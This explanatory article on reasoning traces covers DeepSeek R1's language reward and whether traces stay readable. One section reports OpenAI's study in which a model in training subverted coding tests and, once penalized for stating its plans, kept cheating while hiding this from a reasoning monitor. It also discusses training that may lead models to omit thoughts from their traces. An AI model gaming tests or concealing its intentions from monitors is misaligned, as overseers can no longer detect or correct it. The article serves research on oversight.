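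The figures of 52% and 94% come from a real geometry solution by one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the important step, which begins "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", the model finds a wrong sign. Earlier in the same trace it had written "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect. A reader would probably consider both sentences equally important.

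When a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights worked without its long-reasoning mode, only about 2% of its reasoning steps changed the chance of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was even lower with the mode on. The other steps can still be useful. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a logical expression it can reliably solve. Each partial result is necessary, but the step doesn't change the odds because the model would have written it in almost any continuation. Their method also can't detect small effects, because 50 continuations measure a 50% chance only to within about seven points.

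The researchers then asked whether other models could find the important steps by reading the trace. The best ready-made judge scored only a ninth of what a perfect judge would, given the noise in the measurements, on an overall measure of finding the important steps without too many false alarms. Judges trained on examples did much better, but mainly on traces with wrong final answers. In those traces, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were important. When the final answer was right, only 8% to 16% were, although a perfect judge could have reached about 72%.

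The success on wrong answers may come partly from a judge learning to spot the step that states the final answer, which is often the important step in those traces. The failure on right answers matters more for the quirks, because training reinforces those attempts.

Du and colleagues studied small models doing ordinary maths, mostly with the long-reasoning mode off. The models' traces were readable, so the study doesn't show whether gibberish matters, but it does show that readable text can have no effect on the answer. They also gave one model 100 moral judgment questions. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered. When the question included a hint about the answer, only 15% did, though the model still wrote out its reasoning.

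*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) seems at first to contradict this, because its results suggest that Qwen3-4B uses its written steps to reach its answer. When the researchers replaced the internal state behind a written step with the state for a different fact, the final answer changed to match the new fact in 78.3% of 851 attempts. The same replacement at random positions changed the answer that way only 9% to 12.5% of the time.

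The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Replacing a fact in a step shows whether the model relies on that step once it is written. Comparing continuations from before and after the step shows whether the answer was already likely without it. The model relies on a predictable partial result once it is written, but the answer was already likely before then.

To test whether a garbled passage in QwQ's reasoning helps, a researcher could have the model continue many times from just before it and from just after it. If the chance of a right answer is the same, the passage contributed nothing that the model wouldn't have supplied anyway. This test would also be a better way to choose what to delete before retraining than asking a judge what looks like nonsense, but it would take a lot of compute. With 50 continuations at each step, a trace of 500 steps needs 25,000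 continuations.

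## Why developers reward readable reasoning in one language

DeepSeek wanted R1's reasoning to be readable every time, so it changed the training. Forbidding a word or cutting a passage changes only one trace, and the model will write the same way next time. R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek worked on the readability of its traces in all four.

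### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

The motive was mainly commercial. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that users find a model more engaging when its reasoning sounds like a person thinking aloud, and that they are less satisfied when it mixes languages because the reasoning is hard to follow. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, but DeepSeek-AI wanted its reasoning to use "I".

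To get readable reasoning in one language, DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of questions and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times. It kept only attempts with a right answer and a readable layout, and used automatic filters to remove those that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more, using the annotators' versions as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V3-Base to imitate these examples before any reinforcement learning began.

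R1's chatty manner is partly an editorial decision. DeepSeek-AI attributes the lively style mostly to its own engineering and warns that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Counts of phrases like "Hmm, okay, let me break this down", which appears in one of R1's maths examples, are therefore weak evidence about the effects of outcome-only training. DeepSeek-AI also concedes that R1-Zero's unedited reasoning may have potential that human habits of thought would limit.

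The first round of reinforcement learning added the language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning trace

If 190 of a trace's 200 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.95. DeepSeek-AI added this number directly to the rest of the score.

DeepSeek-AI used the model from this stage to write about 600,000 reasoning examples for the second round of fine-tuning. Some of its output was still "chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek-AI filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It also added about 200,000 examples on other subjects, such as writing and translation. For the reasoning in some of these, it asked a model to write short paragraphs in a conversational tone, avoid formatting marks, and begin by working out what the user needed.

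In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI kept the language reward and lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 to prevent incoherent text. The lower temperature also makes stray foreign words rarer, even before the reward is applied, because it raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. A Chinese word that was a thousandth as likely as the English word it would replace becomes about one 19,000th as likely. R1's published accuracy scores come from more restrictive sampling than its training used, with a temperature of 0.6 and the least likely tokens excluded.

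None of this used much computing power. Making all the fine-tuning examples took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek-AI reports for R1-Zero and R1 together, or about $10,000 at its assumed rental price, not counting the annotators' work. R1 was also slightly more accurate than R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, at 79.8% against 77.9%. But R1 had several kinds of training that R1-Zero did not, so this comparison doesn't rule out that the language reward lowered R1's score.

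### Where the reported loss comes from

DeepSeek-AI says that the language reward slightly lowered performance, but it did not train a second version of R1 without the reward. It measured the drop on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion weights to R1's 671 billion and had learned from the same edited examples. DeepSeek-AI trained this smaller model by reinforcement learning with and without the language reward and plotted the results.

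The language consistency of the model's traces held steady during training with the reward and gradually declined without it. The version trained with the reward did about as well as the other on a maths benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek-AI's description doesn't give the size of the coding loss, and a slight difference between two training runs could easily be due to chance.

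The language result is more informative than the accuracy result. Most comparisons of language mixing before and after reinforcement learning use models that differ in several other ways, but here the starting model and training were the same except for one reward. DeepSeek-AI had also filtered mixed language out of the examples the model had imitated. The model's reasoning still drifted back towards mixing languages, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning for right answers can make this habit more common, at least in a small model.

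If the coding loss is real, the way the formula treats code may be one cause. Program code contains many English words, such as "return" and "while", so a Chinese trace that quotes a lot of code might score lower for language than one that quotes little, even if quoting the code helped. This depends on whether DeepSeek-AI counted code as words, which the formula doesn't specify.

### How hard a small reward can push

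DeepSeek-AI's formulas add the rewards for the answer and the language without weighting either. If the question is in Chinese, a right answer reasoned entirely in English gets the same total reward as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in Chinese. This heavily penalizes switching languages entirely, which is the kind of switching that helps models most when they reason better in English.

Stray words seem to lower the score much less. A trace in which one word in 20 is foreign loses 0.05. If mixing at that rate raised the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points, it would still raise the average total. But GRPO uses the advantage rather than using the total directly, and the advantage depends on how widely the scores in a group are spread.

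Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy question are right, and half score 1.00 for language while the other half score 0.95. Every attempt gets the same points for the answer and the layout, so those points don't affect the advantages. The average language score is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the attempts that score 1.00 get an advantage of (1.00 − 0.975) ÷ 0.025 = +1, and the others get −1. The 0.05 difference in language score therefore produces the same advantages as the difference between right and wrong does when half the attempts are right.

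The table compares this group with two others. Half the attempts in each group score 0.95 for language, and in the middle group, language mixing is equally common in right and wrong attempts.

| Group of 16 | Right, one language | Right, mixed | Wrong, one language | Wrong, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Half right | +1.05 | +0.95 | −0.95 | −1.05 |
| All wrong | – | – | +1 | −1 |

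When half the attempts are right, keeping to one language raises an attempt's advantage by only 0.1, a twentieth of what it adds in the other two groups. The language reward therefore has the strongest effect on questions the model always gets right, where mixing languages can't improve the answer, and on questions it always gets wrong. Without the language reward, neither kind of question would produce a training signal.

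In the bottom row, wrong attempts get as much reinforcement as right ones do elsewhere. Mistakes that are equally common in clean and mixed attempts cancel out, so on average this does no harm. But it adds noise to training, and a model that spends much of its time on questions it can't solve would get a lot of it.

Dividing by the spread can also magnify a tiny difference in reward. If 15 correct attempts contain no foreign words and a sixteenth contains one, the sixteenth gets an advantage of −√15, or about −3.87, however long the trace is. Programs usually add a small constant to the divisor, which would reduce the most extreme values. A reward this sensitive should eliminate stray Chinese quickly, at least on easy questions.

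DeepSeek-V3.2, though, had a language-consistency reward and still sometimes writes 至少 ("at least") in the middle of English reasoning. Its length penalty may be part of the reason. Suppose 16 correct attempts differ in length, and the penalty spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 0.05. One foreign word in a trace of 5,000 words lowers the score by 0.0002. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that into a change of only 0.004 in the advantage. If V3.2's training standardized scores this way, differences in length would have hidden almost all of the signal about single words.

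The language reward also doesn't detect most of the other quirks. "Wait", "marinade" and "watchers" are all English words, so an English trace consisting only of "illusions illusions marinade" would score 1.00. To fix those habits, a developer has to edit the examples, as DeepSeek-AI did, or find the cause, as OpenAI did with the goblin habit. Meta's rule against very unlikely tokens is a third approach, and it works on gibberish in any language.

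### Reading the trace to catch cheating

Developers want readable traces for supervision as well as for users. They can read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to check whether the model is cheating.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps catch cheating, using a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini that was still in training. Each task gave the model a partly written program and told it to make all the tests pass. The model alternated between reasoning and actions, such as editing files, while GPT-4o monitored its work for attempts to subvert the tests. Twice during training, the model discovered a way to cheat that worked in nearly every task, and OpenAI had to fix the tasks. The monitor caught much more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, because the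 model often stated its plans openly, writing things like "Let's hack".

OpenAI then tried to discourage cheating by lowering the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model cheated less than before and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

OpenAI shows one trace from each version. The unpenalized model writes that it can skip all the tests by adding a short function, then adds it. The penalized model writes about a counter that may be going up at the wrong moment, considers changing the program or adapting the test, and then replaces the test's check with a command that does nothing. Someone who read only the penalized model's reasoning would probably take it for ordinary debugging.

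The training rule makes this result unsurprising. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts solve the task honestly, 2 cheat without mentioning it, 6 cheat and announce it, and 6 fail. If the penalty takes away all the credit for announced cheating, four attempts score 1 and twelve score 0. The honest solutions get an advantage of +1.73, and so do the silent cheats. The announced cheats get −0.58, the same as failures. Training then discourages cheating and announcing it together, but it reinforces cheating quietly as strongly as doing the work. (OpenAI's post doesn't specify its training method, so the numbers only illustrate the principle.)

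The experiment also made hiding easier than it would be in practice. To isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, OpenAI penalized the model using a monitor that had access only to its reasoning. A monitor that also read the edited files could have noticed the disabled test. This limits what the experiment shows about detecting cheats, but it doesn't weaken the finding that a model can stop writing down a plan and still follow it.

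OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models. It accepts that light pressure can produce better-behaved models, but expects developers to find it hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intentions. For users who want clean reasoning, it suggests having a separate model summarize or sanitize the trace, which leaves the original unchanged for the developer to monitor.

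A summarizer suits a company that runs its models on its own servers. Anyone who runs R1 at home sees its raw reasoning unless they add one. If DeepSeek wants those users to see tidy reasoning, it has to train the model to write it.

### Rewarding form and rewarding content

DeepSeek's reward depends on the language of the trace, while OpenAI's penalty depends on the plans stated in it. A model that writes in English that it will skip the tests still earns the full language reward. Because that reward gives the model no reason to leave the plan out, it is a much smaller threat to monitoring than a penalty on the plan.

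A reward for form can also change content if the two are correlated. For example, a model that wrote about cheating mostly in Chinese would learn to write about it less if the reward discouraged Chinese, though there is no evidence that any model has this habit. Editing example traces carries a greater risk, because an annotator who makes a trace sound natural also decides what stays in it. If annotators tend to drop false starts and odd remarks, the model learns to leave them out. R1's traces read well partly because of such editing, but that doesn't make them an accurate record of how the model reached its answers.

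The language reward helps users more than it helps monitoring. QwQ's foreign passages nearly always make sense in context, so an automated monitor that knows Chinese could follow them. A monitor is much more likely to miss a shift in the meaning of a common word, such as "aggregator", and the language reward doesn't correct such shifts.

DeepSeek also rewarded more than the form of the reasoning. In R1's last round of training, it used two reward models for general questions, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. The harmlessness model, trained on 106,000 questions with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

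Scoring the reasoning for harm puts pressure on its content, much like OpenAI's penalty. Suppose someone asks R1 for help with something dangerous. In one attempt, R1 reasons through the dangerous details before refusing, and in another it refuses without mentioning them. If the reward model scores the second attempt higher, training teaches R1 to leave such thoughts out of its traces, whether or not they still influence its answers. The effect may have been small, since R1 received these rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek-AI does not report checking for it.

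Schoen blames the loops in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on safety training, which suggests that pressure on traces can also damage their form. He argues that developers who rely on traces to catch misbehaviour should keep them out of alignment training, as a scientist keeps some data aside to test a theory. They could instead give the model tasks that it can get right only by reasoning carefully about the rules, and grade the result. He acknowledges that this wouldn't guarantee an honest trace, but it would give developers some independent evidence of whether the training worked.

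### When graders saw Claude's reasoning

Anthropic's Claude models are the usual example of reasoning that stays readable. Their reasoning was the clearest of any reasoning model's in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, and the server fault that inflated R1's scores didn't affect theirs.

Anthropic may show users most of Claude's reasoning unedited, despite suspicions that it doesn't. One commenter who read the company's system cards reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed its raw reasoning. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did too, except that Anthropic summarized especially long traces, which it said were about 5% of the total. For Sonnet 4.5, it said only that it summarized a very small minority of traces. If that account is right, editing can't explain why most Claude traces read so well.

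Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures about when its graders could see the reasoning. The table combines these with nostalgebraist's summary of Anthropic's statements about the models in between.

| Models | Exposure of the reasoning to rewards |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Graders saw it; Anthropic had unclear priorities about avoiding this |
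| Models before the 4.5 generation | Anthropic rewarded it directly |
| The 4.5 generation | No direct reward, but the models learned from earlier models' traces |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One error in under 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training, and a second, larger error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | The same larger error |

The larger error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. In a passage that a reader quoted under the post, Anthropic says the error affected only graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and maths tasks. Nobody outside the company knows how much difference it made. One test would be to compare Claude's traces on those tasks with its traces on programming tasks, which should be noticeably rougher or more candid if the error mattered.

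Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what its graders received. If 8% of episodes contained the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 would include it is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have found the smaller error at most about one time in 100. A more thorough method is to change only the reasoning in a finished attempt and see whether the score changes.

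OpenAI also accidentally exposed some of its models' reasoning to rewards, although the post praises the company for apparently avoiding this. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found these cases by building a system that detects such exposure automatically and running it over past training.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude's reasoning looks the way it does. He guesses that Claude writes much less of its thinking in its traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect shaped the traces indirectly. Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answer and sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so training that rewards a polished, friendly answer could also polish the reasoning. The examples that Claude imitates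 before reinforcement learning could add to this if some of them show a model doing reasoning that it doesn't write down.

Most developers probably apply some pressure toward readable reasoning, since the same weights write the reasoning and the answer. They can also add pressure by showing traces to the people who rate a model's responses. Those ratings may reflect how the reasoning reads, and a reward model trained on them can pass on that preference even if its input never includes a trace.

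### Would reasoning stay readable without the pressure?

Almost every finished model has had some pressure on its reasoning traces, so researchers disagree about what would happen without any. Schoen expects words to drift in meaning unless a developer prevents it. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn expect reasoning to stay fairly close to ordinary language as long as it starts out readable.

Schoen starts from the models whose early stages are visible: R1-Zero, o3 before its safety training, and Meta's code model. He thinks Claude's reasoning looks like it has been under pressure, partly because its traces lack even mild compression. Developers commonly penalize length, which should lead a model to write "linter complaining" instead of "The linter is complaining", but Claude's traces keep the full sentence. He worries that researchers who credit clean traces to better training will stop asking whether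 the company trained the reasoning to look good.

nostalgebraist thinks o3 is the exception and that Claude isn't. He has read traces from many families of models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and finds all of them much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Several are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning, so neither ability nor the amount of training seems to account for the strangeness. His reading covers the o3 traces from before safety training too. They don't get stuck in loops, but he still finds them harder to follow than any other model's.

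The reasoning of Claude's 4.5 generation did not become harder to read after Anthropic stopped rewarding the traces. To nostalgebraist, this seemed to count against the claim that large-scale reinforcement learning always makes reasoning unreadable unless developers directly penalize unreadability. He suggested that imitating the clean traces of earlier models had protected these models, as a good starting point might protect any model.

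Schoen answered that Anthropic had probably never trained a Claude model without pressure on its reasoning, because of the leaks and because rewards for the answer also affect the reasoning. The disclosures about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview support his claim for those models, but not for the 4.5 generation, whose only known link to direct pressure is through the traces it imitated. nostalgebraist replied that nobody knows whether a leak makes reasoning more or less readable. Anthropic's graders had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning, and when OpenAI deliberately trained o3's traces, they became less readable.

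One commenter defended the idea that reasoning is readable by default with a comparison to grammar. Outcome-only training puts almost no direct pressure on a model to write grammatical traces, yet most traces are grammatical because the model learned grammar in pretraining. This matches the calculation for inert text. The argument is weaker for long training runs, since inert text can drift and length penalties directly discourage full sentences. In R1's case, a clean start was not enough. The small model in DeepSeek-AI's experiment had imitated edited traces and still became less consistent in its language. R1 itself had a clean start and a language reward, and DeepSeek-AI still found some of its output chaotic after the first round of reinforcement learning.

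That evidence comes from one developer, and it concerns language mixing and general messiness more than vocabulary. Both sides rely mostly on o3 when they argue about whether ordinary words take on private meanings. 1a3orn thinks developers can choose readable traces each time they repeat the cycle of imitation and reinforcement learning, and that they will want to, because he sees no gain in reasoning like o3's. Schoen replies that training still causes the problem, even if developers could fix it with better training.

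Another participant, who shared 1a3orn's expectations, said he would not change his mind even if all of OpenAI's traces were unreadable, because they come from one company's methods. He wanted to see the same thing happen elsewhere. To satisfy him, a developer would have to take one model with readable reasoning and train it twice at full scale, which would be expensive. One run would use rewards that depend on the trace and the other would reward only the outcome, on tasks where the style of the answer earns no reward. The developer would then publish traces from several points in both runs. DeepSeek-AI has done a version of this for language mixing, with a model about a hundredth of R1's size.
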